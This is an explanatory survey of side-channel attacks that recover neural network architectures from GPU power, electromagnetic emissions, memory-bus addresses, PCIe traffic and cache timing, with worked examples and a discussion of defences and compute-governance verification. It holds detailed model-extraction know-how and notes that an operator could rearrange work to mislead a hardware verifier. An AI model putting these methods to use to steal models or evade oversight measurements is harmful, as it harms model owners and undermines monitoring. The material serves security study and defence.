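# Recovering neural network architectures from GPU power, timing and memory traces

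## How running a neural network leaves a measurable trace

Side-channel recovery of neural network architectures is a branch of hardware security. A side channel is a measurable by-product of computation, such as time, power or radiation, that carries information about the computation. Researchers first used side channels to extract secret keys from cryptographic devices. In the late 2010s, some of them found that they could also work out much of a neural network's structure by measuring the hardware that runs it, without opening the model's files. Others have since become interested in using the same measurements to let an outside party check what an AI company's chips are doing.

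Most of the attacks try to recover a network's architecture, which consists of its layers, their order and their hyperparameters. A layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result on. Hyperparameters here are the numbers that fix a layer's shape, such as the width of a filter or the count of channels. The architecture does not include the weights, which training adjusts, so two networks with the same architecture can have entirely different weights. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, point out that neighbouring layers have to agree in size, which helps the attacker a good deal. If one layer puts out 128 channels, the next must take in 128, so a good measurement of one layer also partly reveals the shape of the next.

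### From a layer to GPU kernels

Most large networks run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes the chip as a set of streaming multiprocessors, which do the arithmetic, fed from a large external memory (DRAM) through a shared on-chip cache. NVIDIA's A100 has 108 multiprocessors, a 40-megabyte cache and 80 gigabytes of DRAM, which can deliver up to 2,039 gigabytes a second. A program launched on the GPU is called a kernel. This is unrelated to the "kernel size" of a convolution, which is the width and height of its filter.

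One convolution layer will serve as the example throughout. It has a 3×3 kernel, 64 input channels and 128 output channels, and it works on maps of 56×56 points. The filter moves one point at a time (stride 1), and a border of zeros one point wide (padding 1) keeps the output maps at 56×56. For a single image the sizes are these:

| Quantity | Calculation | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 64 × 56 × 56 | 200,704 |
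| Weights | 128 × 64 × 3 × 3 | 73,728 |
| Output | 128 × 56 × 56 | 401,408 |

To produce one output value, the GPU multiplies 576 inputs (3 × 3 × 64) by 576 weights and adds the products. Doing this for every output value amounts to multiplying a 3,136 × 576 matrix by a 576 × 128 matrix, which takes about 231 million multiply-adds. Most of the heavy layers reduce to this operation, called general matrix multiplication (GEMM). NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* lists fully connected, recurrent and convolutional layers as examples. A layer's hyperparameters therefore set the dimensions of a matrix product, and those dimensions govern how long the product takes and how much data it moves.

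A layer does not always correspond to a single GPU kernel, however. According to NVIDIA's *Convolutional Layers User's Guide*, the company's cuDNN library can compute a convolution as a GEMM, or it can first transform the data, by a Fourier transform or a method called Winograd, and do simpler arithmetic on the result. The library can choose by rule of thumb or by timing the alternatives. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) counted more than 10 kernels for a single convolution under some of these methods, and between 65 and 1,500 for a typical network of the time. Software can also fuse two layers, such as an addition and the activation after it, into one kernel. An observer who has separated every kernel in a trace (the time series recorded from a side channel) therefore still has to decide which kernels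 belong to which layer.

### From a kernel to a signal

Some kernels spend their time on arithmetic and others on waiting for memory. NVIDIA sorts them by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. The example layer has an intensity of 383.8 on a batch of 256 images with two-byte numbers, while a ReLU activation, which replaces every negative value with zero, has an intensity of 0.25.

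NVIDIA's older V100 performs at most 125 trillion operations a second on such numbers and moves about 900 gigabytes a second to and from memory. The convolution needs 118 billion operations, which take 0.95 milliseconds, and 308 megabytes of memory traffic, which takes 0.34 milliseconds. The two overlap, so the layer takes 0.95 milliseconds and uses a little over a third of the memory bandwidth. If a ReLU follows as a separate kernel, it reads and writes every output value of the convolution. This moves 411 megabytes and takes 0.46 milliseconds at full memory bandwidth, with the arithmetic units almost idle. These are ideal figures, and real kernels fall short of peak rates and often read the same input more than once, but the pattern holds. When the ReLU starts, the rate of memory traffic nearly triples and arithmetic almost stops. Pooling and normalization layers behave similarly, so they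 are easy to tell from a large convolution but harder to tell from one another.

The change in activity alters power consumption because transistors draw current when they switch. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) gives the standard formula for this dynamic power as P = αCV²f, where α is the fraction of the time that transistors are switching, C is the capacitance they charge, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The value of α differs from kernel to kernel. Transistors also leak current whether or not they switch, and this static power adds a background that carries little information about the workload.

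Current in a wire produces a magnetic field, and the field around a GPU's power cable rises and falls with the load. Maia and colleagues found that they could tell a network's steps apart by eye in this signal. The boundaries between steps are especially clear because the GPU has to finish one step before it can start the next, so it idles briefly in between and the signal drops sharply.

Magnetic signals of this kind fade within a short distance, called the near field. A GPU also emits radio waves, which reach further, into the far field. Its memory clocks and voltage regulators radiate continuously at fixed frequencies, and the running network's memory accesses make this emission stronger or weaker. As in AM radio, the clock signal acts as the carrier wave and the network's activity as the programme it carries. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues write the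 emission as a product, s_EM(t) = s_carrier(t) · s_DNN(t), and use it in ModelSpy, an attack that works from several metres away.

The signal that Maia and colleagues measured at the cable depended on the kind of operation, not the particular numbers in it, which helps an attacker who wants the architecture but can't control the data. The trace also depends on the software library, the GPU model and the batch size. A larger batch strengthens the signal by using more of the GPU, but once the whole chip is busy, it lengthens the signal instead. Batch size can also determine whether arithmetic or memory limits a layer's speed. In NVIDIA's guide, a linear layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has an arithmetic intensity of 315 operations per byte at a batch size of 512, where arithmetic is the limit, and 1 at a batch size of one, where memory is. An attacker therefore buys similar hardware,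 runs networks whose layers he knows, and trains a classifier on the labelled traces before measuring the target.

### Where the observer stands

How much of this an observer can measure depends on their access. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) divides attackers into those with physical access to the machine and those who work remotely through software. It also distinguishes passive attackers, who only observe, from active ones, who disturb the hardware to make it leak more, for example by manipulating its clock or voltage. Most experiments on recovering architectures place the attacker in one of four positions.

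The first observer is a co-tenant, another customer whose program runs on the same machine or GPU, as is common in cloud computing. The co-tenant has no physical access to the hardware and no permission to read the neighbour's data, but can notice competition for shared parts, for example when their own data is no longer in a cache or their own kernel takes longer than usual. Cloud providers use partitions to prevent this, with mixed success. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a spy program that distinguished 10 known GPU workloads with 94% accuracy, although spy and victim ran in separate hardware partitions of the GPU. The result held for workloads that use memory allocated by the operating system, which many programs may not do.

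An owner of the host has much more access. He controls the operating system, can read performance counters (hardware registers that count events such as memory reads) and can attach equipment to the connections between chips. The model on his machine may still belong to someone else, because companies sell devices with a network inside and install models on customers' own servers. Hu and colleagues describe an attacker who opens one such device and uses what he learns against every other device that carries the same model. *InferNet* (2023) cites an earlier attack with this level of access, Hermes, which recovered complete models without loss by reading unencrypted traffic on the PCIe link between processor and GPU.

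Maia and colleagues assume an observer who can physically reach the device but cannot run code on it. He places a sensor within millimetres of the GPU's power cable and sends inputs of known size to the network. He needs neither the content of the inputs nor the network's outputs. Xiao and colleagues assume an observer with an antenna in the next room, who sends no queries and knows neither the input size nor the batch size. His signal is much noisier because he is farther away.

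A verifier, the party that checks how computing hardware is used, can measure a GPU from the same position as the attacker with the probe. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamp a current probe around the supply cable of one GPU. They assume that the verifier owns the probe and that the operator, who runs the hardware, controls all the software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the verifier also has the operator's declaration of what the GPU is doing and reference recordings of permitted workloads, and the operator cannot touch the probe. The verifier therefore has better information than a thief. But an operator under inspection knows about the measurement, as the victim of a theft usually does not, and can rearrange the work to mislead the verifier.

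### Recognizing a model and reconstructing one

Some published accuracies in this field measure closed-set identification, in which the observer has a list of known models and chooses the one that produced the trace. *InferNet* compares its own attack with three earlier attacks of this type. The lists ranged from 5 to 90 candidates, and the reported accuracies were 99% or 100%. These results may be conclusive for models on the list, but unless the designer adds a way to decline, a classifier of this kind assigns every trace to some entry on the list, even if the trace came from a previously unseen network.

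Open-set reconstruction means recovering the layers of a model that was not among the training examples, so there is no list of candidates to choose from. Xiao and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a 100-layer network in which each layer is one of five types. There are 5^100, or about 10^70, possible layer sequences, even before counting hyperparameters. Identifying one of them takes about 232 bits of information from the trace, compared with at most 6.5 bits for picking one model out of 90.

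Trying candidate architectures one after another is impractical at this scale. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier effort that worked only from a model's inputs and outputs. It used 40 GPU-days on a simple chain of seven layers, even though the searchers already knew the number of layers and their types. Side-channel attacks avoid this problem through layer segmentation, which labels each moment of the trace with the type of layer running, so the attacker can identify layers individually instead of guessing the whole architecture at once. Errors still accumulate across layers. If a classifier names each layer correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all the layers of a 100-layer network right in only 37% of cases. At 95% per layer, it almost never does.

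The method works in practice because real networks are far from random sequences of layers. Designers repeatedly put normalization after convolution and activation after normalization. Hu and colleagues compare this regularity to language, in which the rest of a sentence helps a listener make out a badly heard word. Because the classifier relies on these patterns, it may mistake an unconventional design for an error and correct it. Even in the open-set case, the sequence can be new, but the layer types and hyperparameters must be familiar from training. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their system has difficulty with, for example, even-sized convolution kernels, which its training data lacked.

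Two measures of success recur. Segmentation accuracy is the percentage of time steps in a trace that carry the correct layer label. The normalized Levenshtein distance, or NLD, ignores time and compares the two lists of layers. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted sequence into the true one, and divides by the length of the true one. Suppose the true network has eight layers:

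convolution, ReLU, convolution, ReLU, pooling, linear, ReLU, linear

and the attacker's prediction has seven:

convolution, ReLU, convolution, pooling, linear, normalization, linear

Correcting the prediction requires inserting a ReLU after the second convolution and replacing the normalization with a ReLU. Two edits divided by eight layers gives an NLD of 0.25. A perfect prediction scores 0, and one with many extra layers can score above 1.

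The measures can disagree sharply. If the two missed ReLUs together occupied 4% of the running time, and the classifier labelled everything else correctly, segmentation accuracy would be 96% even though the reconstruction got a quarter of the layers wrong. A brief error in the middle of a long convolution also affects very few time steps, but it turns one layer into three unless smoothing removes it. The NLD is therefore the better measure of structure. Neither measure covers the hyperparameters, and papers usually report the share of correct hyperparameter estimates separately.

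### Training and inference

So far the network has only been doing inference, which means answering queries by running forward passes. In a forward pass, data goes in at the first layer and results come out at the last. Training follows the forward pass with a backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse and works out how each weight contributed to the error. An optimizer update then changes the weights.

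For the example layer, the backward pass consists of two matrix products, one for the gradients of the inputs and one for the gradients of the weights. NVIDIA's guide gives the dimensions for a batch of 256 images. The forward pass multiplies an 802,816 × 576 matrix by a 576 × 128 matrix. The backward pass multiplies an 802,816 × 1,152 matrix by a 1,152 × 64 matrix to get the input gradients, and a 576 × 802,816 matrix by an 802,816 × 128 matrix to get the weight gradients. The shapes differ, but each product takes the same 59 billion multiply-adds, so the backward pass through this layer takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

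The update performs a few operations on every weight in the model, with very little arithmetic relative to the memory traffic. Even the simplest version has to read each weight and its gradient, then write the new weight. For a model with 4 billion weights, using two-byte numbers, this moves 24 gigabytes of data, which takes about 12 milliseconds at the full memory bandwidth of an A100. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory to limit the speed of this phase and the phase to look quieter than the forward and backward passes. In their recordings, the update made training stand out most. Gradient accumulation, a common way of saving memory, runs several forward and backward passes before each update, so a short recording could miss the update.

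### Why attackers want an architecture

One motive for recovering a network's architecture is to fool the model. An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that lead a network to the wrong answer, such as a road sign with stickers that cause a car's vision system to misread it. Designing these changes efficiently requires access to a network's internals. An attacker who lacks access to the real network can build an imitation, called a surrogate model, and hope that inputs that fool the surrogate will also fool the original. This works better when the two networks are alike. In 2019, Hu and colleagues tested targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong answer. The attacks succeeded 75.9% of the time with the architecture they had extracted, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% without it.

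Xiao and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage, and their results suggest how much detail it requires. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a surrogate built from the reconstructed architecture fooled a vision transformer 59% of the time, against 24% for an ensemble of standard networks, most of which belonged to a different family from the victim. When the victim was ResNet-101, a deep convolutional network, the reconstruction succeeded 56% of the time, and so did a surrogate built on its smaller relative ResNet-34. Knowing the victim's family worked as well in that case as recovering the architecture layer by layer, so closed-set identification may often be enough for this purpose.

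The other motive is commercial. Finding a good design takes long and expensive experiments, companies keep the result confidential, and some charge for every query. Maia and colleagues describe an attacker who copies the design and trains the network himself, avoiding both the cost of developing the design and the query fees. He would still need training data and computing power, because the architecture doesn't include the trained weights.

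## Reading the traffic to memory and across the PCIe bus

The traffic between a chip and its memory is the closest of these traces to the computation itself. In *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks through Side-Channel Information Leaks*, Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) showed how much this traffic reveals by attacking an accelerator, a chip that only runs neural networks and is much simpler than a GPU. The accelerator encrypted everything it stored in external memory, so an observer on the memory bus could not read the inputs, weights or intermediate results. But it still had to send the memory the address of each access and whether it was a read or a write, and it sent these unencrypted. Hua and colleagues used only this information and the timing of each access. A 2026 survey by Mohammadi and colleagues still presents this work as the representative attack on memory access patterns.

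### How the layers separate

During inference, an accelerator only reads the weights, but it both writes and reads the intermediate results, called feature maps. One layer writes them and a later layer reads them back. So when the chip reads from an address it has just written to, one layer has finished and the next has begun. An observer who cuts the trace at these points gets one segment per layer.

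The observer can then sort the addresses within each segment. The layer's output is at the addresses the chip wrote to, and its input is at the addresses the chip read after writing to them in an earlier segment. Addresses that the chip reads but never writes to must hold weights. The observer counts distinct addresses rather than accesses because a chip may fetch the same data several times. The method also finds connections that skip over layers. SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, has three, and each would show up as a layer that reads results from two earlier places.

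### From sizes to dimensions

The observer now has three sizes for each layer. If the maps and filters are square, four equations tie the sizes to the layer's hyperparameters. Here W is the width of a map, C the number of channels, K the kernel size, S the stride and P the padding, and the half-brackets mean rounding down:

- Input = W_in² × C_in
- Output = W_out² × C_out
- Weights = K² × C_in × C_out
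- W_out = ⌊(W_in + 2P − K) / S⌋ + 1

This leaves seven unknowns for four equations. The unknowns are all whole numbers, which rules out almost every solution the equations would otherwise allow.

Take the example layer, with 200,704 input values, 401,408 output values and 73,728 weights. These factor into 2¹² × 7², 2¹³ × 7² and 2¹³ × 3². The number of weights has no factor of 7, so neither channel count can have one, and the 7s in the input and output must come from the widths. Both widths are therefore 7 times a power of two, and both channel counts are powers of two. The 3² can only come from the kernel, so K is 3, 6, 12 or some further doubling. Suppose also that the padding is less than half the kernel size, and that the stride is no larger than the kernel, since otherwise the filter would skip part of the input. Then seven shapes remain:

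| Input | Output | Kernel | Stride | Padding | Multiply-adds (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56×56×64 | 56×56×128 | 3×3 | 1 | 1 | 231 |
| 112×112×16 | 56×56×128 | 6×6 | 2 | 2 | 231 |
| 224×224×4 | 56×56×128 | 12×12 | 4 | 4 or 5 | 231 |
| 448×448×1 | 56×56×128 | 24×24 | 8 | 8 to 11 | 231 |
| 224×224×4 | 112×112×32 | 24×24 | 2 | 11 | 925 |
| 448×448×1 | 112×112×32 | 48×48 | 4 | 22 or 23 | 925 |
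| 448×448×1 | 224×224×8 | 96×96 | 2 | 47 | 3,699 |

Timing helps rule out the last three shapes, which need 4 or 16 times as much arithmetic as the others and so should take noticeably longer to run. The top four need the same amount of arithmetic and produce the same output. They differ only in the shape of their input, which is the previous layer's output. If the observer already knows that the previous layer produces 64 maps of 56×56 points, only the true solution is left. He therefore starts at the network's input, whose shape he usually knows, and works forward.

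Sometimes two solutions fit a layer, and the attacker has to keep both while working out the next one. This happened when Hua and colleagues attacked AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolution layers. The second layer could have produced either 256 maps of 13×13 points or 64 maps of 26×26, since both contain 43,264 values. Each option left one solution for the third layer, a 3×3 kernel in one case and a 6×6 kernel in the other. Both kernels produce 384 maps of 13×13 points, so the fourth layer had a single solution. The first layer had two solutions and the fifth had six, partly because the accelerator ran pooling together with the convolution before it, and pooling adds its own hyperparameters. Altogether, 24 networks fitted the trace. Hua and colleagues trained them all, and their accuracy ranged from about 46% to 59%. An attacker who only wants a good network could do the same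 and keep the best one, even if it isn't the original.

Designers of large networks tend to repeat one building block, which helps limit the number of candidates. For SqueezeNet, the equations allowed 329 combinations, but only nine if all eight of its blocks were assumed to be identical. Hua and colleagues also found that three passes through the training data were enough to show which candidates were poor, while full training takes about 70.

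*Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) describes a later attack that also uses the order in which the accelerator moves its data. These chips save energy by keeping some data in place for reuse. Some designs keep the weights and others keep the partly finished outputs, and the resulting traffic pattern depends on the layer's dimensions. With this extra information, the attack fully recovered well-known benchmark networks on both designs.

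### DeepSniffer and the GPU

All of this is harder on a GPU. A convolution runs as several kernels that pass temporary data to each other, so a read that follows a write does not always mark the end of a layer. The GPU's cache also serves many reads before they reach the bus, and the hardware shuffles the addresses that do get there. The observer therefore gets only approximate sizes, but the calculation above needs exact ones, because the factors of a weight count that is off by even 1% are useless.

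Hu, Liang and colleagues dealt with this in *DeepSniffer* (2020), the published version of the attack they had described a year earlier, by identifying the layer types first, from rough measurements, and estimating the dimensions last. Hua and colleagues had derived the dimensions first and then inferred the layer types from them.

It describes each GPU kernel by five numbers:

- the time from launch to completion
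- the volume of data read from memory
- the volume written
- the ratio between what the previous kernel wrote and what this one writes, which approximates the ratio of input to output
- how far back in the sequence the kernel's inputs come from

Finding the last number requires the memory addresses. An observer with less access, such as someone using an electromagnetic probe, could still get the others, and Hu and colleagues argue that these are enough for networks whose layers form a simple chain.

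The traffic from a single kernel doesn't reliably identify its layer type. Normalization and ReLU, for example, both read a feature map and write one of the same size. A classifier that looked at single kernels got about 30% of them wrong, and over half in deeper networks. Hu and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from speech recognition. An LSTM, a type of network that carries information along a sequence, estimates how likely each kernel is to belong to each of seven layer types. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) then searches for the most probable sequence of layers and merges neighbouring kernels that belong to the same layer, as it merges short slices of sound into a single letter in speech. CTC suits the problem because the training data only needs to list the layers in order, without marking which kernels belong to each.

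The training data came from about 8,500 randomly generated networks, a fifth of which Hu and colleagues kept aside for validation. They then tested the system on published designs. The 2019 version of the paper reports the errors as normalized Levenshtein distances:

| Network | NLD |
|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.017 |
| VGG-16 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.067 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.068 |
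| Inception | 0.117 |
| NASNet-Large | 0.132 |

The error grows with the complexity of the network, from plain chains of layers such as VGG to networks with many parallel branches such as Inception and NASNet. Without the sequence model, the kernel-by-kernel classifier's error rose from 0.18 to 0.5, while the full system's rose only from 0.065 to 0.104. The full system's remaining mistakes were fairly harmless. In ResNet-34, it added a few ReLUs that weren't there, but it got the convolutions and additions right.

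To find the connections, DeepSniffer compares the addresses that each layer reads with those that every earlier layer wrote. Any overlap counts as a connection, so a partial trace is enough. DeepSniffer estimates the dimensions from the ReLUs. A ReLU's reads miss the cache more than 98% of the time, so the volume it reads over the bus is nearly the size of the feature map. The ReLU after the example layer would read about 401,000 values, and the attacker can then use this size for the layers on either side. These estimates were up to 98% accurate for most layer types. For the remaining hyperparameters, Hu and colleagues assumed a stride of 1, tried common kernel sizes and picked at random among the combinations that fitted.

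Their reconstruction of ResNet-18 raised the success rate of adversarial examples to 75.9%, even though its layer dimensions were partly guesswork. Surrogates from elsewhere in the ResNet family reached 43%, and the best unrelated surrogate reached 25.5%. So knowing the family helped, and knowing the order and connections of the layers helped more. But the test was small, with one victim model and 1,000 images from ten classes, and Xiao and colleagues found no such gap for ResNet-101.

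A bigger reservation is that Hu and colleagues took the volumes and times from the performance counters of an NVIDIA K40, a GPU from 2013, instead of probing a bus. The counters give a clean total for every kernel, whereas a real probe would record a stream of individual accesses that the attacker would have to divide into kernels. In the 2019 paper, Hu and colleagues did test inaccurate volumes. Random errors of 30% raised the distance on the validation networks from about 0.08 to 0.16, so the method degrades slowly. They did not test what happens when kernels go missing or run together. DeepSniffer is therefore good evidence that volumes and times reveal most of a convolutional network's structure, but weaker evidence that an attacker could obtain them with a probe.

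*Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (2022) sorts hints about a network's architecture by whether they come from the cache, DRAM or the kernels themselves. It also adds two hints from unified memory, in which the CPU and GPU share one address space and the system moves data between them as needed.

### Hermes

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) shows that an attacker can recover entire models from traffic on the PCIe bus, which carries much more than events and sizes. The attacker has bought a device that contains a private network. The seller may have encrypted the disk and protected the program on the processor, but the attacker can insert a protocol analyser, a commercial instrument for debugging PCIe, between the processor and the graphics card and record the traffic while the network runs on a single image.

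Before a GPU can do any work, the CPU has to send it each kernel's machine code, the weights, and a launch command with the kernel's settings. None of this was encrypted, but it was hard to interpret because NVIDIA does not publish the formats and only 1% to 2% of the packets mattered. Zhu and colleagues first ran known networks on the same types of GPU with NVIDIA's profiler on, and built a database that linked each kernel's code to a layer type and recorded where each hyperparameter appeared in the launch command. They could then look up every kernel in the victim's traffic. The launch commands also contained the addresses that each kernel reads and writes, which they used to work out how the layers were connected and to find the weights.

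The commands that transferred the largest blocks of weights did not give a length, so Zhu and colleagues used the dimensions they had already read to calculate how many weights to collect, as K² × C_in × C_out. Hua and colleagues had used the same equation in reverse, to work out the dimensions from the number of weights.

They tested the attack on three consumer cards, the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti, with three networks: a small digit classifier, a VGG-16 with 15 million parameters and a ResNet-20 with about 274,000. Reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes. On 10,000 test images, each copy had the same accuracy as its original. The copies lacked only the dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a network during training and do nothing afterwards.

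Hermes has a similar goal to the other attacks in this field, but it intercepts content instead of using a side channel. Zhu and colleagues read the size of a 3×3 kernel directly from the launch command, rather than inferring it from how long the convolution took or how much data it moved. Hermes therefore can't show how finely an observer could classify workloads from physical signals, and its perfect accuracy isn't comparable with DeepSniffer's error rates because the two attacks solve different problems. It also works only if the traffic is unencrypted, whereas Hua and colleagues assumed encryption from the start.

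The analyser's storage limited the size of the models it could record. It could store 4 gigabytes in each direction, and a VGG-16 of about 500 megabytes produced slightly more traffic than that. Zhu and colleagues expected an analyser with 64 gigabytes to handle the models of the time. A language model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes before any overhead. A server sends the weights to the GPU only once, when it starts up, so someone who begins recording later would miss them.

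### What encryption leaves visible

Zhu and colleagues named encrypting the bus as the first defence, but ordinary GPUs could not do this in 2020. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs support it through confidential computing, a mode in which the hardware prevents the machine's owner from accessing the customer's program and data. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), this mode encrypts data and kernel code on the PCIe bus, as well as traffic on NVLink, the connection between GPUs. Data in the GPU's own memory, called HBM, stays unencrypted because encryption would slow down every access, but the hardware controls who may read it.

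| What an observer might want | With confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Kernel code, settings and weights crossing the PCIe bus | Encrypted |
| Size, direction and timing of PCIe transfers | Visible, unless the system pads or delays them |
| Contents of GPU memory | Unencrypted, behind access control |
| Addresses on the GPU's memory bus | Unencrypted, but hard to reach |

This stops Hermes, at least where customers turn it on. Jain and colleagues say it adds roughly 10% to 20% to latency and that most inference runs without it.

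Encryption does less against someone who only wants the architecture, because it doesn't hide how many bytes cross the bus or when. When a server loads that 70-billion-parameter model, about 140 gigabytes cross the bus, which alone gives a fair idea of the model's size. Even a co-tenant with no probe can notice when the bus is busy, because his own transfers slow down. While the model runs, the bus carries requests, results and launch commands. DeepSniffer's design relies on launches and completions to time each kernel, and it is unclear whether an observer could still identify them in encrypted traffic. Software can also send the GPU many kernels in one batch, which would hide the individual launches.

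Hua and colleagues showed that encrypting the contents of memory does not protect the architecture if an attacker can see the addresses on the memory bus. Encrypted HBM would therefore protect the weights but not the architecture. The main protection for the addresses today is packaging. On a card like the K40, the memory chips sit beside the GPU on the circuit board, and a probe can reach the wires between them. HBM sits inside the same package as the GPU, so tapping it would mean opening the package without breaking the chip. Jain and colleagues nevertheless count hardware probing, along with attacks on the firmware, among the ways to get at data in HBM.

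If a verifier's monitor recorded only the volume and timing of transfers on an encrypted bus but could attribute them to individual kernels, it would have most of what DeepSniffer needs to list the layers of a customer's network. Customers may overlook this risk because the monitor would not read the contents of the transfers.

### Hiding the memory layout

Oblivious RAM, a cryptographic technique, fully hides memory addresses by constantly moving and re-encrypting data, so that an observer can't tell whether two accesses concern the same item. According to Hu and colleagues, it can increase memory traffic up to tenfold, which rules it out for a GPU that often has to wait for memory already. It also leaves the total amount of traffic and its timing visible. Adding fake reads and writes would have less overhead, but DeepSniffer tolerates noisy traffic volumes, which suggests that random ones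 would achieve little. Hu and colleagues thought it more promising to fake the pattern of reading back earlier results, so that the attacker finds connections that don't exist.

CloakLM, Jain and colleagues' proposed defence, has a narrower aim. Widely used programs for running language models, such as PyTorch and vLLM, store the weights in large unbroken blocks and read them in a regular order. Someone with a raw copy of the memory can therefore see where each layer begins and its shape, without the software's own records. Jain and colleagues cite the TunnelS attack, which makes such copies through a modified driver while the PCIe bus is idle.

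CloakLM breaks up this order in software. It shuffles weights within and between layers and scatters them across physical memory, while the serving program keeps a valid map and computes as before. It also shapes the traffic on the PCIe bus so that less bandwidth is available for copying. Jain and colleagues tested it on LLaMA and Qwen models and report that they ran at nearly their original speed. They describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and they don't claim to stop an attacker who has taken over the operating system or can read the map.

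CloakLM probably does little to hide the architecture. Each layer still reads the same number of weights, and if the model runs at nearly its original speed, its kernels take nearly the same time. CloakLM moves the weights, but the links between layers run through the feature maps. Most of the five numbers that DeepSniffer collects for each kernel should therefore stay much the same. This hardly matters for LLaMA and Qwen, because their developers have published the architectures, and a company that runs its own version of one mainly needs to protect the weights.

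## Timing caches to recover matrix sizes

The attacks on the memory bus relied on a probe or a profiler. A co-tenant has neither, but can time their own reads. A processor keeps recently used data and program code in a cache, and reading from the cache is several times faster than reading from main memory. A processor's cores usually share the largest cache, so one program's activity changes how long another program's reads take.

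The Flush+Reload attack works when the attacker and victim share a page of memory. Some systems save space by keeping a single copy of code that several programs use, such as a mathematics library. The attacker removes one line of this code from the cache, waits, and times a read of it. If the read is fast, the victim has run that part of the library in the meantime, which brought the line back into the cache.

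Prime+Probe doesn't need shared memory. The cache can store the data at each memory address in only one small group of lines, called a set. The attacker fills a set with data, waits, and reads the data back. If the read is slow, another program has pushed some of the data out. Prime+Probe is noisier than attacks that use shared memory, because the cache doesn't always replace the line the attacker expects.

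Both methods show when the victim used a particular line or set, but not what the victim's memory contains. If the line holds program code, the attacker learns when the victim ran a particular function.

### Counting blocks

In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020) used both methods on image classifiers running on a CPU. For one classifier, they cut the number of possible architectures from trillions to 16. They chose CPUs because companies such as Facebook and Amazon ran much of their inference on them at the time.

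The attack exploits the way a CPU does matrix multiplication (GEMM). To multiply a large m × k matrix by a k × n matrix, the library cuts them into blocks that fit in the cache and works through the blocks in nested loops. On the machine that Yan and colleagues used, OpenBLAS cut m into blocks of 512 and k into blocks of 256. One function copied the blocks of the first matrix, and another copied the second matrix into a buffer in strips of 24 columns. The attacker watched one line of code in each function, checking every 2,000 processor cycles, and counted the calls.

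The example layer multiplies a 3,136 × 576 matrix by a 576 × 128 matrix. With these block sizes, the counts would be:

| Dimension | Block size | Blocks counted | Possible values | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m (points in the output map) | 512 | 7 | 3,073 to 3,584 | 3,136 |
| k (kernel area × input channels) | 256 | 3 | 513 to 768 | 576 |
| n (output channels) | 24 | 6 | 121 to 144 | 128 |

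Counting therefore gives each dimension to within one block. Timing narrows m and k further. When a dimension isn't a whole number of blocks, OpenBLAS divides what is left evenly between the last two. It would process the 3,136 rows as five blocks of 512 and two of 288. The time for a block is roughly proportional to its size, so the last block should take about 56% as long as a full one, and the attacker can calculate:

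m = (7 − 2) × 512 + 2 × 0.5625 × 512 = 3,136

In the same way, k comes out as one block of 256 and two of 160, or 576.

Real timings contain errors, but an attacker can use the structure of the network to correct most of them. If the output map is square, m must be a square number. The closest squares to 3,136 are 3,025 and 3,249, so an estimate that is off by 50 still identifies a 56×56 map. Yan and colleagues also assumed that designers choose channel counts in multiples of 64, which leaves 128 as the only option for a count between 121 and 144.

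The attacker still needs the kernel size. The value 576 is the kernel's area multiplied by the number of input channels, which allows the same four shapes that timing left in the attack on the encrypted accelerator. As in that attack, the previous layer's output channels determine which shape is correct. There are 64 of them, and dividing 576 by 64 gives 9, so the kernel is 3×3. The attacker could have skipped the timing here, because no other square number multiplied by 64 falls between 513 and 768.

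Comparing the sizes of a layer's input and output maps reveals its padding. If a 3×3 kernel leaves a 56×56 map the same size, the layer must have added a border one point wide.

An attacker can infer other parts of the architecture from the number of matrix products and from what happens between them. A convolution on a batch of eight images runs as eight identical products in a row, so counting them gives the batch size. If a connection skips layers, the processor has to add an earlier result to the current one, which makes the pause before the next product longer than the matrix sizes would suggest. The two results must have the same dimensions, which limits where the connection can start. Activations don't use GEMM, but sigmoid and tanh usually call the system's standard mathematics library, while ReLU doesn't need it. An attacker who watches that library can tell them apart.

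### How far the candidates narrowed

Yan and colleagues attacked VGG-16 and ResNet-50 running on OpenBLAS and on Intel's closed-source MKL library. Both networks repeat a few designs many times, so the counts below cover only VGG-16's five distinct layers and ResNet-50's four distinct modules.

| Candidate architectures | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
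| OpenBLAS, either method | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The attacker would then train the remaining candidates, as in the attack on the accelerator. Yan and colleagues estimated two GPU-days per network at about $3 an hour, which comes to roughly $2,000 for the 16 versions of VGG-16 and $74,000 for the 512 versions of ResNet-50.

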